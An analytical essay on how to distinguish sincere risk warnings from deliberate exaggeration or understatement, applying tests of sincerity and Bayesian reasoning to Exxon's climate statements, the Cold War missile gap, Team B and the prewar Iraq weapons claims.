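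When the stakes are unequal, a speaker can argue for precautions without exaggerating the risk. Suppose she puts the risk at 10 percent and the stakes are the same as in the surprise-attack example, so precautions are worthwhile once the risk reaches 5 percent. Listeners who believe it is 2 percent would wrongly refuse them, while those who believe it is 40 percent would make the same choice as those who believe it is 10. But listeners at 40 percent may also support a drastic measure that makes sense only above 25 percent, which the speaker's own estimate doesn't justify. If she instead tells them the risk is 10 percent and argues that this is high enough to act on, they can decide for themselves which measures are worthwhile.

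### Applying the rule to reassurance

The same rule applies to people who play down a danger. Suppose a lobbyist privately puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 10 percent, and the lawmakers he is addressing put it at 8 percent. He tells them that nobody has ever seen an AI system cause a catastrophe. The statement is true, but if he knows it will lower their estimate to 1 percent, he has broken the rule as the alarming speaker did. He has left out that, even if the risk were 10 percent, nobody would expect to have seen a catastrophe yet.

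Measuring distance in percentage points is too lenient on speakers who understate a small risk. Suppose a speaker who believes the risk is 1 percent tells listeners who put it at 3 percent that the idea is science fiction, and they drop to 0.01 percent. Their distance from the speaker's belief has shrunk from 2 points to about 1, so the speaker passes the test. In odds, however, the listeners have gone from about three times too high to about a hundred times too low. A speaker can understate a 1 percent risk by at most 1 point but can overstate it by up to 99, so for small probabilities only the odds version of the test holds alarm and reassurance to the same standard.

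The basic rule also permits silence. A researcher who fears a 10 percent chance of catastrophe, and says nothing to colleagues who think it is 2 percent, hasn't moved them away from her view. Whether she should speak depends on her role, as it would for an engineer hired to inspect a town's dam. If she says "5 percent" to avoid sounding extreme, her colleagues may move from 2 percent to 5, which is closer to her estimate, but she has lied to them about what that estimate is.

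## What evidence can tell error from deliberate exaggeration

Whether an exaggeration is deliberate depends on the speaker's belief, which nobody else can observe. Historians, courts and critics have to infer that belief from what the speaker said, wrote and did.

A false warning is weak evidence of intent, since the engineer who told the town 20 percent when the right figure was 5 could have been mistaken or dishonest. The size of the error doesn't help much either. Herring and Robinson point out that politicians know how damaging it is to get caught lying, so they look for other ways to mislead. A careful deceiver may therefore stay close to what he can defend, and so make a smaller error than a sincere alarmist, who has no reason to hold back.

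### Gaps and drafts

Critics of a government often compare its confident public claims with the doubtful intelligence behind them. This comparison is better evidence because it shows what information the government had. But the speaker may not have read the intelligence, may have known something that wasn't in the files, or may have trusted his own judgement over his analysts'. Scholars who use this method reach different verdicts. Andrew Doig and Mark Phythian applied it to Britain's case for invading Iraq and concluded that Tony Blair had "knowingly exaggerated", while Mearsheimer applied it to the American case and concluded that the Bush administration had lied. Herring and Robinson find it unclear how the two verdicts differ.

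They first establish that a text was misleading, then trace how it became so, using successive drafts and the messages of the people who worked on them. Suppose the engineer's first draft warns that the dam "could fail in an exceptional flood", and the published version warns that it "is likely to fail". If a surveyor found a new crack in between, the change may be honest. If all that came was a note from the mayor asking for something to spur the council to act, somebody probably changed the wording for its effect. It also matters whether people answered objections by defending the wording's accuracy or only its effect, as officials in Washington did with Truman's 1947 speech.

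Tracing changes between drafts can also mislead, because an editor may strengthen a draft whose author was too timid. Herring and Robinson considered this explanation for the British dossier on Iraq's weapons, but found nobody on record who had defended the changes that way. Even a full set of drafts may not reveal what one person believed, since several people usually write an official text and the person who signs it may not know why a caveat disappeared. After tracing the dossier's changes, Herring and Robinson still could not decide whether Blair's most confident claim was a lie or self-deception.

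### Eight tests of sincerity

Many speakers leave no drafts, so critics need other tests. The most direct is to compare what a speaker says about a danger in private with what he tells the public at about the same time. If an engineer warns a town about its dam on Monday and writes to his brother on Tuesday that the dam will stand for decades, he has almost certainly exaggerated. Cramer used this kind of evidence in *National security panics* when she examined leaders' private deliberations. The test fails if the speaker also needed to persuade the private listener, or if he changed his mind between the two statements.

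What a speaker believed before having a stake can show whether the stake created the belief. If an engineer called a dam unsafe years before anyone offered him the repair contract, the contract can't explain why he first thought so. It may still explain why he didn't change his mind when better data arrived. The evidence of the earlier belief has to be a record made at the time, because people tend to remember their old opinions as closer to their current ones than they were.

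A sacrifice is evidence of belief if only a believer would make it. If the engineer moves his family out of the valley, for example, that is strong evidence against deliberate exaggeration, though a self-deceived engineer would move too. A sacrifice is less convincing if it also brings publicity or influence. Critics can also expect too much of believers. Someone who sees a 10 percent chance of human extinction still has good reason to pay into a pension, because she thinks there is a 90 percent chance that she will need it.

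How a speaker treats contrary evidence can reveal bias, and sometimes that he knew his warning was exaggerated. A self-deceived engineer avoids reading a reassuring survey or finds excuses to dismiss it, while a deliberate exaggerator may read it, accept it and keep it from the council. Proof that he understood the survey and hid it is much stronger evidence of deliberate exaggeration than proof that he ignored it. Checking reassuring reports more strictly than alarming ones may also be reasonable, since people could drown after a false all-clear, while a false alarm might only waste money.

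Critics can also watch how the speaker responds to correction. The clearest sign of dishonesty is conceding to experts that a figure is wrong and then repeating it to the public. Refusing to accept a correction is weak evidence of dishonesty, because sincere people also defend their mistakes and the correction may itself be wrong. Correcting errors promptly doesn't prove honesty, since a deceiver can admit small errors to protect a large one.

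Errors that all exaggerate the danger suggest a common cause. If each error were independent and equally likely to make the danger look larger or smaller, all eight in a set would exaggerate it only once in 256 cases. But one mistaken assumption could produce all eight. So could checking only the reassuring reports for mistakes, which leaves errors in the alarming ones uncorrected. Critics may also have collected only the errors that supported their case. A one-sided pattern is therefore good evidence of bias, but it does not show what kind of bias produced it.

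If people who don't share the speaker's stake reach the same estimate, the speaker's interest is no longer needed to explain it. If an engineer from another country who expects no contract also says 20 percent, the first engineer's figure becomes more believable. But the second engineer has to work from the raw measurements, because otherwise he may only be repeating the first. Even independent agreement shows only that an honest person could believe the warning. The first engineer might privately reject a view that others hold sincerely.

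The last test concerns statements for which the speaker could face legal penalties, such as sworn testimony or reports to investors. Lying in these statements is riskier, so a speaker who publicly predicts disaster but assures investors that the danger is remote needs to explain the discrepancy. A warning in a company's report to investors is weaker evidence of belief, because companies have more to fear from omitting a risk than from listing an unnecessary one, and lawyers can write that almost anything "could" happen. Liability also deters misleading omissions less than false statements, and witnesses at a later inquiry have reputations to protect.

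### Combining the tests

Each test changes the odds between explanations, and Bayes' rule shows by how much. Suppose an executive has warned the public about a danger. A historian starts with a probability of 0.5 that she is sincere, meaning that she reached her view honestly, whether or not it is right. He puts the probability that she is self-deceived at 0.2 and the probability that she is exaggerating deliberately at 0.3. He then finds private letters in which she is more alarmed than in her speeches.

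He estimates how likely such letters would be under each explanation. A sincere executive might tone down her fears in public, but many wouldn't, so he puts the chance at 0.3. A self-deceived executive is just as afraid and has the same reasons to tone it down, so her figure is also 0.3. A deliberate exaggerator believes less than she says in public and would write such letters only to fool the recipient, so he puts her figure at 0.03. He multiplies each explanation's starting probability by the chance of the letters under it, then divides each result by their total, 0.219.

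| Explanation | Starting probability | Chance of such letters | Product | Probability after the letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.150 | 68% |
| Self-deceived | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.060 | 27% |
| Deliberate | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.009 | 4% |

The letters nearly rule out deliberate exaggeration, but sincerity is still 2.5 times as likely as self-deception, just as it was before he found them. Finding more letters that express the same alarm wouldn't change that ratio, because sincere and self-deceived executives would both write them.

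Finding no such letters is much weaker evidence, because most sincere executives in this example wouldn't have left any either. The chance of finding none is 0.7 if the executive is sincere and 0.97 if the executive is deliberately exaggerating, so the probability of deliberate exaggeration rises only from 30 to 37 percent.

To tell sincerity from self-deception, the historian needs evidence that is more likely under one than the other. Suppose he also finds that she expressed the same alarm in a student essay, long before she had anything to gain from it. He might put the chance of finding such an essay at 40 percent if she is sincere, 10 percent if she is self-deceived and 20 percent if she is exaggerating. Together with the letters, the essay raises the probability of sincerity to 88 percent and lowers self-deception to 9 percent and deliberate exaggeration to 3 percent.

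All these numbers are illustrative, and a historian who chose others could reach a different conclusion. The calculation also assumes that the letters and the essay are independent under each explanation. It treats the three explanations as covering every case, but they leave out Frankfurt's bullshitter, who has no private estimate to discover, and anyone who is partly self-deceived and also exaggerates. Writing the numbers down at least lets critics identify which assumption they dispute.

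### How far to trust private records

The figure of 0.03 assumes that deliberate exaggerators rarely leave false private records. If the executive expected her letters to leak, she might have written them to be leaked. Raising the figure to 0.15 would raise the probability of deliberate exaggeration from 4 percent to 18 percent. Twenty such letters would not lower that probability much, because someone who staged one could have staged them all.

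Historians ask who the writer of a record expected to read it. An official who knows that his emails may become public can put the respectable reason in writing and give the real one by telephone. Diaries written for publication are even less reliable. Alastair Campbell, Tony Blair's communications chief, wrote in his published diary that the Iraq dossier was the work of the intelligence agencies, but Herring and Robinson found that communications staff were closely involved in drafting it.

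It also matters who chose which records to release. An opponent may leak the one memo in which an executive calls a danger overblown and withhold fifty in which she fears it, and her friends could do the reverse. A government can black out passages that would change the meaning of the documents it releases. A historian needs the surrounding files, and some idea of what is missing from them, before treating one sentence as evidence of a settled belief.

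Records are more convincing when they embarrass their author or were made for a practical purpose. An order for flood pumps is better evidence that an engineer fears a flood than a solemn diary entry, because he would need the pumps even if no historian ever read the order. Agreement between people who could not have coordinated their accounts also helps. But historians start with different assumptions. Some historians of the Iraq war largely accept leaders' accounts of their motives unless documents clearly contradict them, while others distrust those accounts because leaders have an incentive to look well-meaning.

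### Exxon's scientists and its public statements

The same methods can test whether someone has deliberately played a danger down. If an oil company sincerely doubted that burning its products would warm the planet, its internal papers should show roughly the same doubts as its advertisements. Supran and Oreskes (2017), in *Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)*, tested this on 187 documents from Exxon, Mobil and ExxonMobil, which the first two formed in 1999. They recorded whether each document expressed acceptance or doubt that global warming was real and caused by people.

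Because honest scientists had doubts too, the study treated doubt about whether warming was happening as reasonable in documents up to 1990, and doubt about whether people were causing it as reasonable up to 1995. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change first reached those two conclusions in those years. Among documents that took a position, 80 percent of the internal ones and 83 percent of the peer-reviewed papers acknowledged human-caused warming. Only 12 percent of the companies' paid, editorial-style advertisements in *The New York Times* did, while 81 percent expressed doubt.

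In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (2023), Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes examined 16 temperature projections by ExxonMobil's scientists, found in 12 documents from 1977 to 2003. Between 63 and 83 percent were consistent with later warming, depending on the measure and on whether related projections were counted separately. The average projection was 0.20°C of warming per decade, compared with 0.19°C in 18 academic and government projections from about the same period. Several of the company's public statements were hard to reconcile with its scientists' work.

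| Subject | Scientists' work for the company | Public statement |
|---|---|---|
| Climate models | About as accurate as independent models | 1999: the chief executive called them "completely unproven" |
| Detecting human-caused warming | Possible by about 2000, give or take five years | 2004: uncertainties still limited judgements of the human role |
| Carbon dioxide at 600 parts per million instead of 450 | 1982: about 1.3°C more warming | 2015: the chief executive said "We do not really know" the effects |

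In judging honesty, the accuracy of the forecasts matters less than the fact that managers received the scientists' conclusions. Nobody in 1982 could check a forecast for 2019, and an executive could sincerely have doubted one that later came true. James Black, an Exxon scientist, briefed the company's Management Committee on the greenhouse effect in 1977, and a 1982 briefing that contained one of the projections circulated widely among managers.

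People can receive a forecast without believing it, however. In Scientific American's *Exxon's Own Models Predicted Global Warming—It Ignored Them*, Ed Garvey, who worked on climate science at Exxon in the late 1970s, described good scientists and "our corporate board not listening." Executives who dismissed the forecasts because they disliked the implications may have deceived themselves before they misled anyone else. Both studies mainly compare what one group of employees wrote with what others told the public. Like a comparison of a politician's speech with an intelligence file, this doesn't show whether the speakers believed what they had been told.

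The closest thing to drafting evidence is an internal company memo from 1988, which set out a strategy to "emphasize the uncertainty in scientific conclusions" about the greenhouse effect. The memo shows that the company planned its emphasis for an audience. It doesn't prove that its author disbelieved the message, because under Supran and Oreskes' own rule, doubts about whether warming was real were still excusable in 1988. The company was still making similar claims in the early 2010s, when sincere doubt was much less plausible.

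ExxonMobil called the 2017 study "inaccurate and preposterous" and maintained that its statements had been consistent with its understanding of climate science. After the 2023 study, a spokesman quoted by Common Dreams said that critics were recasting "well-intended, internal policy debates" as a disinformation campaign. He also said that the company's understanding had developed along with that of other scientists, and pointed to more than 50 peer-reviewed publications. The publications are a good answer to the charge that Exxon hid its research, since five of the 12 documents with projections were published papers. But newspaper readers seldom see technical journals, and a company can still mislead people about findings it has published.

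Vijay Swarup, an ExxonMobil vice president, objected more specifically that the 2017 study had conflated Exxon and Mobil, which were separate companies until they merged. Exxon's memos can't show what Mobil's executives believed when Mobil bought advertisements before the merger. In *Reply to Comment on 'Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)'*, Supran and Oreskes (2020) answered with a 1983 Mobil report. It noted "considerable scientific uncertainty", but also included estimates that doubling carbon dioxide could warm the world by 1.7 to 3.3°C, and mentioned possible restrictions on fossil fuels. The report shows that Mobil knew about the danger, but is weaker evidence that Mobil accepted the estimates. Swarup also complained that the study covered under 3 percent of the available advertisements. Supran and Oreskes replied that at most 4 percent took a position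 on global warming, and that a wider review of 1,448 advertisements had strengthened their conclusion.

The researchers had their own views and interests. ExxonMobil's *Understanding the #ExxonKnew controversy* (2021) quotes a 2015 post in which Oreskes had already declared that Exxon deliberately misled the public. A law firm that represents several of the governments suing oil companies also paid her for three and a half hours of consulting in 2017. ExxonMobil paid for the critical review that Swarup cited. None of this changes what the documents contain, and anyone can check how the researchers classified them. A more serious worry is that outsiders can't tell how typical the documents are. The 2017 study used 32 internal documents from nearly two decades, mostly ones that journalists had obtained or the company had chosen to publish.

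*Exxon accurately predicted global warming from 1970s* notes that Exxon also won a 2019 case in New York over whether it had misled people about climate change. According to the company, the state's investigators had by then turned from its climate research to how it allowed for future climate policies in its business decisions, so the victory is weak evidence that the newspaper advertisements were sincere. The documents are strong evidence that the companies misled the public, but a case against a particular executive would need evidence of what that person believed when approving an advertisement.

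## The missile gap and Team B

Historians now know how many long-range missiles the Soviet Union had in 1961, so they can say how far American forecasters overestimated the number, but the reasons are harder to explain. The people who spread the alarm included analysts with nothing to gain, a presidential candidate, and generals who wanted bombers, and they did not all see the same evidence. A similar question arises about Team B, a panel of outsiders who reviewed the CIA's work in 1976 and found Soviet aims far more threatening than the agency had.

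### From a bomber gap to a missile gap

At a Moscow air show in July 1955, American attachés counted 28 of the new Bison long-range bombers. Air Force Intelligence assumed the factory had built about twice that number. By 1956 the official forecast was that within four or five years the Soviet Union could have 500 bombers able to reach the United States. The journalist Fred Kaplan tells the story in a chapter of Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA collection on the missile gap.

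Some of the 28 Bisons may have been the same planes flying past again. CIA economists got a better estimate of production from the tail numbers. The Air Force assumed that the factory built Bisons in batches of ten, but the last digit of a tail number never went above 4, which meant that the batches were of five and output was half what the Air Force had assumed. Garthoff, in *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, puts the eventual Soviet force at no more than 150 heavy bombers, plus about 50 that served as tankers.

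The discovery should also have cast doubt on the reasoning behind the forecast. Air Force analysts had calculated that the Soviets would need about 500 bombers to attack America's bases and cities, and assumed that this was their aim. But in August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and in October launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. According to Kaplan, Air Force Intelligence essentially changed "bombers" to "ICBMs" and kept the 500. The CIA's sceptics went along because they had doubted the Air Force's arithmetic but not its view of Soviet aims. They concluded that Moscow must have decided to build missiles instead, much as Jervis would have expected.

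The Strategy Bridge's *National Styles, Strategic Empathy, and Cold War Nuclear Strategy* (2022) attributes American misjudgments of Soviet forces to mirror-imaging, the assumption that an opponent thinks as one's own side does. America relied on long-range bombers, so analysts expected the Soviet Union to do the same. The Soviet Union instead gave priority to medium-range bombers and missiles that could hit Europe, and Garthoff shows that American forecasters underestimated both. People who were simply trying to make the Soviet Union look as strong as possible would not have underestimated these weapons.

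### The forecasts and the photographs

The intelligence agencies regularly produced a joint forecast, and an agency that disagreed could add a dissenting footnote. The table shows how many ICBM launchers they expected the Soviet Union to have by mid-1961. The 1957 figure comes from Garthoff, and the others come from Bird and Bird's collection.

| Date of forecast | Joint forecast or CIA | Air Force | Army and Navy |
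|---|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | Up to 500 | Agreed | No separate figure |
| February 1960 | 140–200 | 185 | Low end of the joint range |
| August 1960 | Between the services' figures | About 200 | About 50 |
| June 1961 | 50–100 | At least 120 | "A few" |
| September 1961 | 10–25 | Dissented, expecting a faster build-up | Agreed |
| Actual number | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The forecasters had little evidence. In February 1959 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, announced that his country had organised the mass production of ICBMs, and CIA analysts accepted this as fact. Yet the Soviets had tested only six ICBMs by August 1958 and had then paused. CIA, Army and Navy analysts thought the pause indicated technical trouble, while Air Force analysts thought it meant that the missile worked and deployment had begun. In early 1960 a joint working group reviewed about 95 suspected launch sites and could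 confirm only the test range. The Air Force maintained that American intelligence was missing the evidence, which was possible because U-2 spy planes had photographed only part of the country.

Analysts had to show that the missiles did not exist, and their U-2 flights over the Soviet Union ended when Soviet forces shot one down on 1 May 1960. That August, the first fully successful spy satellite brought back more usable photographs than all 24 of those flights. In the spring of 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the CIA and the British, reported that the missile gap was a hoax and that the Soviet ICBM force barely existed. By the end of the summer, new photographs had shown that suspected launch sites were either not launch sites or barely under construction. On 21 September the US intelligence agencies cut their estimate of Soviet ICBM launchers to between 10 and 25. The United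 States was ahead by 1961 and probably had been since 1959.

### Bias or interest?

The political scientist Jonathan Renshon has studied the missile gap as a case of biased overestimation. He has also written about the fundamental attribution error, people's habit of attributing others' actions to character even when they know circumstances dictated those actions. In an experiment he cites in Harvard Magazine's *Willing to War*, students rated speakers as more left-wing if they praised Fidel Castro, even though the students knew the experimenters had assigned the speeches. A forecaster with this habit would see each Soviet missile as proof of hostility and overlook how cost, technical trouble and fear of attack affected Soviet decisions. The Air Force's dissents fit this description well. Its intelligence chief insisted in 1960 that the Soviets were seeking decisive superiority, while the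 other agencies thought the Soviets mainly wanted to deter an attack.

Kaplan gives more weight to money. A large Soviet force justified a large American one, and therefore a bigger share of the defence budget for the Air Force. The Army and Navy competed for the same budget and had reason to prefer low estimates of Soviet strength. Each service's estimates matched its interests almost perfectly.

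In August 1960 even the Army and Navy expected about 50 Soviet launchers, and the true number turned out to be four. Neither service had anything to gain from a large Soviet force, so self-interest doesn't explain their error. The Air Force's budget could explain only the additional 150 launchers in its own estimate, and officers who had spent their careers preparing for a Soviet attack might have believed in those too. CIA analysts had no bomber budget to protect. At a discussion recorded in the JFK Library's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*, Kaplan said that they were reluctant to accept low numbers because a few dozen missiles could not carry out the first strike they thought Moscow was preparing. British analysts worked from much the same raw intelligence and came closer on ICBMs, which also suggests that American assumptions caused much of the error.

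The Army and Navy's greater accuracy doesn't show that they were more honest. Low figures served their interests, and the head of naval intelligence had refused for years to believe that the Soviets had tested an atomic bomb.

Analysts at RAND, a research institute that the Air Force sponsored, adopted the error without knowing that anyone disputed it. After 1958 they received only the Air Force's numbers. They thought they were being cautious when they tested their conclusions against an attack with 150 or 250 Soviet missiles, because they did not know that some agencies expected only 50. This was close to blowback, except that the figures came from a sponsor rather than from the analysts' own predecessors.

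### What Eisenhower hid and what Kennedy knew

Cramer thought electoral politics was one of the two causes that best explained the 1960 panic. It played a part as early as the summer of 1958, when Thomas Lanphier, who worked for the company that made America's Atlas missile, told Stuart Symington that the CIA was undercounting Soviet tests. Symington was a Democratic senator, a former Secretary of the Air Force and a likely candidate for president. He took Lanphier to see Allen Dulles, the CIA's director. An Air Force colonel investigated the claim and found nothing to support it. Symington then gave President Eisenhower a letter warning that the intelligence community was misleading him.

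Eisenhower had good reason to disagree. He had asked an aide to find out what had happened to the bomber gap, and knew how the forecasters had gone wrong. He also had photographs from the U-2 and data from a radar in Turkey, but both were secret and he told nobody in Congress about them. He could only tell Symington that the senator's sources did not know everything. A president with no evidence could have said the same, so Democrats understandably thought his officials were fools or liars. Publishing the photographs might not have settled the argument, because the U-2 had missed most of the areas where the Soviets might have put missiles.

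John F. Kennedy was better informed about Soviet missiles than people often suppose. Day's *Of myths and missiles* cites a letter in which Dulles told Eisenhower that he had briefed Kennedy for slightly over two hours on 23 July 1960, on subjects that included Soviet missiles. Kennedy still told a television audience in October that the Soviets were "going to be ahead of us in those very decisive weapons", according to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*.

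The briefing doesn't prove that Kennedy was lying. The joint forecast current that July predicted that the Soviets would have at least 140 launchers by mid-1961, while American plans from 1957 called for only 65 Atlas missiles in 1961. On those figures, a Soviet lead was a reasonable prediction. When Kennedy asked how the United States itself stood, Dulles referred him to the Defense Department. But Defense Secretary Thomas Gates had said in January that there was no gap, and a study that the Arms Control Association quotes found that Kennedy "chose to believe the Air Force numbers". Choosing the more useful of two official figures without asking why they differed would be motivated credulity.

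Kennedy later joked about the missile gap on a secret White House recording. Robert McNamara, his defence secretary, blames the "myth" on emotional but patriotic people in the Pentagon, and Kennedy, laughing, calls himself one of those who spread it, "a patriotic and misguided man". He could have made that joke whether he had exaggerated knowingly or made an honest mistake. In 1963 he asked for a study of how the missile gap had come about, which suggests that he did not already know the whole story. Day proposes comparing Kennedy's speeches from before and after the briefing. If he became more careful, he had probably learned that he was overstating the danger. Finding no change would show little, because the CIA itself still estimated that there was a gap.

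### Why the CIA invited its critics in

After 1961 the forecasters underestimated Soviet forces instead. In 1964 they expected the Soviet Union to have between 400 and 700 ICBMs by mid-1970, but it had 1,371. Albert Wohlstetter, one of RAND's leading strategists during the missile gap, made the pattern public in 1974. In *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?*, he checked 51 long-range predictions about Soviet missiles and bombers that American defence secretaries had made between 1962 and 1971. The middle of the predicted range was too high only twice, and the top reached the true figure only nine times. On average, the number of Soviet ICBMs grew about three times as much as the secretaries had predicted.

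The errors in the 51 predictions were not independent, because many of the predictions covered overlapping years and they shared the assumption that Moscow needed only enough missiles to destroy some American cities. Wohlstetter suspected that embarrassment over the missile gap had also encouraged officials to make low estimates. Still, his evidence refutes the claim, common at the time, that the United States always overestimated Soviet forces. He warned against going to "the opposite extreme".

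Members of a presidential advisory board on intelligence wanted outsiders to examine the same secret data as the CIA and write a rival estimate. William Colby, then the CIA's director, refused in 1975, but his successor, George H. W. Bush, agreed the next year. Cahn's *How We Got Oversold on Overkill* calls the decision a concession to the Republican right, which was challenging President Ford in an election year. Two of the three panels studied technical questions. The third, led by Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, studied Soviet objectives and became known as Team B. Its members included General Daniel Graham, William Van Cleave, Paul Wolfowitz and Paul Nitze, who had led the drafting of NSC-68. Arms Control Wonk's *Team B* (2012) observes that Bush chose people "not known for underestimating the Soviet threat".

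Team B's *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976) describes the panel's task as finding out whether "a good case could be made" that Soviet aims were more ambitious than the CIA thought. Speakers in a debating tournament have a similar task, and the experiments on debaters suggest that even honest people become more convinced of a case while building it. The panel's members insisted they had tried to be objective, and they may well have been sincere.

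### How Team B inferred Soviet intentions

Team B argued that the CIA relied too much on "hard" data, such as photographs and missile counts, and interpreted it as if Soviet leaders thought like Americans. Americans saw nuclear war as mutual suicide, so the CIA assumed that the Soviets wanted missiles only to deter an attack. The panel preferred "soft" evidence about how Soviet leaders thought, particularly their political and military doctrine, and their past behaviour. It concluded that Soviet leaders were seeking global dominance, believed that they could fight and win a nuclear war, and might feel that the ability to do so was within reach. It thought the danger might peak between 1980 and 1983.

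The charge of mirror-imaging had merit. Garthoff, one of Team B's severest critics, agrees that the CIA had misread Soviet priorities in this way. But that didn't make the opposite assumption correct. Generals everywhere write about how to win wars, even if their political leaders have no intention of starting one. The panel also judged the two sides by different standards. It thought the Soviet build-up "certainly exceeds any requirement for mutual deterrence", although the United States, which said it wanted only deterrence, had built larger forces. Garthoff calculates that the Soviets added 1,050 missiles and bombers in the five years to 1972, and the Americans had added 1,060 in the previous five years.

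The best-known example of the panel's reasoning concerns submarines. American missile submarines were safe as long as nobody could find them, and navies usually find submarines by listening for them. The panel looked for a Soviet system that could detect them another way. According to Cahn, it took its failure to find such a system as evidence that "there could well be one". Garthoff also writes that the panel regarded the lack of information as ominous instead of reassuring.

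Suppose an analyst starts with a 20 percent probability that the system exists, and thinks a real system would have a 50 percent chance of escaping detection. Finding nothing should lower the probability to 11 percent. If the Soviets could hide the system perfectly, finding nothing would leave it at 20 percent. To argue that finding nothing raised the probability, the panel would have needed evidence that this result was more likely with a working system than without one, for instance because the Soviets hid their successes and let their failures show.

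Cahn and Garthoff both opposed Team B, and both are paraphrasing its report. The excerpts that the *Journal of Policy & Strategy* reprinted in 2025 omit the submarine passage, but in them the panel reasons in much the same way about Soviet caution. Team B attributed the Soviet leaders' "habitual caution" less to prudence than to their awareness that they were still weaker, and predicted that they would grow bolder as the balance shifted. Careful behaviour therefore did not count against the view that they were aggressive, which bold behaviour would have confirmed. The prediction could at least be tested, and ten years after the report Mikhail Gorbachev was proposing radical disarmament.

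### The leak and the campaign

The press soon reported the panel's main conclusions. Nitze, Pipes and Van Cleave also helped lead the Committee on the Present Danger, a group formed that year to warn Americans about a "Soviet drive for dominance". In 1977 Pipes published an essay arguing that Soviet leaders thought they could fight and win a nuclear war.

These public warnings closely matched what the panel had written in secret. By the private-public test, this is evidence against deliberate exaggeration, but it is not conclusive, because the secret report, like NSC-68, was also meant to persuade. Team B did not accuse the CIA of lying. It blamed what it saw as the agency's errors chiefly on mirror-imaging. It added that analysts had sometimes seemed inclined to play down the Soviet build-up because they knew an alarming estimate could hurt arms-control talks.

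### The verdicts on Team B

Garthoff concludes that virtually all of Team B's criticisms of the CIA were wrong, and that the panel's corrections always made the danger look larger. The panel expected the Soviets to have perhaps 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but they had 235. It described a relentless build-up just after Moscow had slowed the growth of its military spending. Team B also helped spread fear of a "window of vulnerability", a period when Soviet missiles could destroy America's land-based missiles in a surprise attack. According to Lawyers, Guns & Money's *the soviet missile threat* (2008), the researcher Pavel Podvig found that the Soviet programme had never posed a serious threat of that kind, though he did not think it benign.

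The panel's defenders care more about its method. The introduction to the 2025 excerpts credits Team B with changing how the CIA assessed the Soviet threat, and argues that mirror-imaging still distorts American intelligence. The panel was also partly right about what the Soviets wanted. Former officials in the National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* said Moscow had sought superiority, especially in ICBMs, because it feared the United States was trying to stay ahead. Team B had dismissed the idea that Soviet programmes were largely a reaction to American ones.

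In 1989 the CIA reviewed its forecasts from 1974 to 1986 and found that it had consistently overestimated how fast Moscow would modernise its strategic forces. By that measure, the forecasts that Team B's sponsors attacked as complacent were already too high. Team B probably did not cause the later overestimates, since Garthoff finds that it had little direct effect on the estimates.

In 1993 the General Accounting Office, which investigates for Congress, concluded that military officials had exaggerated Soviet weapons in the 1980s and misinformed Congress about them. Cahn quotes Caspar Weinberger, defence secretary for most of that decade, as replying, "You should always use a worst-case analysis in this business." He added that if the country had won the Cold War by too much, "so be it".

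If underestimating a threat would do more harm than overestimating it, officials can be justified in buying weapons against a threat that probably doesn't exist, but not in telling Congress that the worst case is the likely one. Weinberger's argument also assumes that excessive precautions only waste money. If the former Soviet officials were right about Moscow's motives, American precautions helped to produce the missiles that American officials feared.

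### Who believed the warnings

Khrushchev is the clearest case of deliberate exaggeration, and he was exaggerating his own country's strength. According to the Arms Control Association, when his son asked why he boasted about missiles he didn't have, he answered that the number was unimportant and that "the important thing was that Americans believed in our power".

The CIA's estimators and RAND's analysts almost certainly believed the high figures during the missile gap. George Keegan probably did too. As an intelligence officer for the Air Force's bomber command, he gave briefings about Soviet missiles hidden in barn silos and monasteries. In 1976, as head of Air Force Intelligence, he briefed Team B, and he repeated his warnings in public after he retired. Few people would keep up a pretence for so long. But he had trained in a group whose job was to imagine horrifying things the Russians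 might be doing and then look for evidence, a method better suited to confirming fears than to testing them. The members of Team B also seem to have believed their warnings, and several used them to campaign for policies they already wanted.

Symington exploited the alarm for votes, and Lanphier exploited it for missile contracts. Both may still have believed it. Lanphier took his claim directly to the CIA's director, which would have been risky if he had made it up, because the director was the person best placed to disprove it.

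It remains unclear whether Kennedy sincerely misperceived the threat or deliberately exaggerated it, because the figures available to him could have supported an honest warning. It is also unclear for Weinberger, because someone who always plans for the worst case may not have a separate opinion about what is likely. The question may have no single answer for the Air Force as a whole. One general signed its dissents, and his signature doesn't show what the officers who supplied the numbers believed.

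## The Iraq weapons claims

The United States and Britain invaded Iraq in March 2003 after warning that Saddam Hussein had chemical and biological weapons, wanted nuclear ones and might arm al-Qaeda. American-led teams searched the country and found no stockpiles. *Did We Get Lied Into War?* (Behreandt, 2008) quotes a Senate report's postwar findings that Iraq had ended its nuclear weapons programme in 1991 and did no work on biological weapons after 1996. The Bush administration blamed faulty intelligence, while many of its critics concluded that it had lied. The case for war contained several claims, which both explanations treat as one, and officials had much better grounds for some than for others.

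### What the Senate committee found

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on Whether Public Statements Regarding Iraq by U.S. Government Officials* (2008) is the fullest American comparison of officials' public statements with the intelligence available at the time. The committee checked five major speeches by President Bush, Vice President Cheney and Secretary of State Colin Powell, along with other statements from the months before the war, against hundreds of intelligence documents that predated the invasion. Crail notes in *Senate Committee Completes Iraq Intel Probe* that the committee did not base its 16 conclusions on postwar discoveries, so it did not blame officials for missing facts that nobody yet knew.

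The committee also did not judge motives. Its Democratic chairman, Rockefeller (2008), told the Senate in *Prewar Iraq Intelligence* that when a statement lacked support, the committee "renders no judgment as to why". Its findings therefore concern the gap between the statements and the evidence, and do not directly address what the speakers believed.

| Claim | What the agencies had concluded | What officials said | What the committee concluded |
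|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq had chemical and biological weapons | Yes, with high confidence | Iraq "possesses and produces" them (Bush) | Substantiated, though some statements left out doubts about chemical production |
| Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme | Most agencies thought so, but some disagreed | Iraq was seeking enrichment equipment, "with absolute certainty" (Cheney) | Generally substantiated, but without the disagreements |
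| Iraq and al-Qaeda were partners | They had contacts but no partnership | Saddam "aids and protects" al-Qaeda members (Bush) | Contacts substantiated, partnership not |
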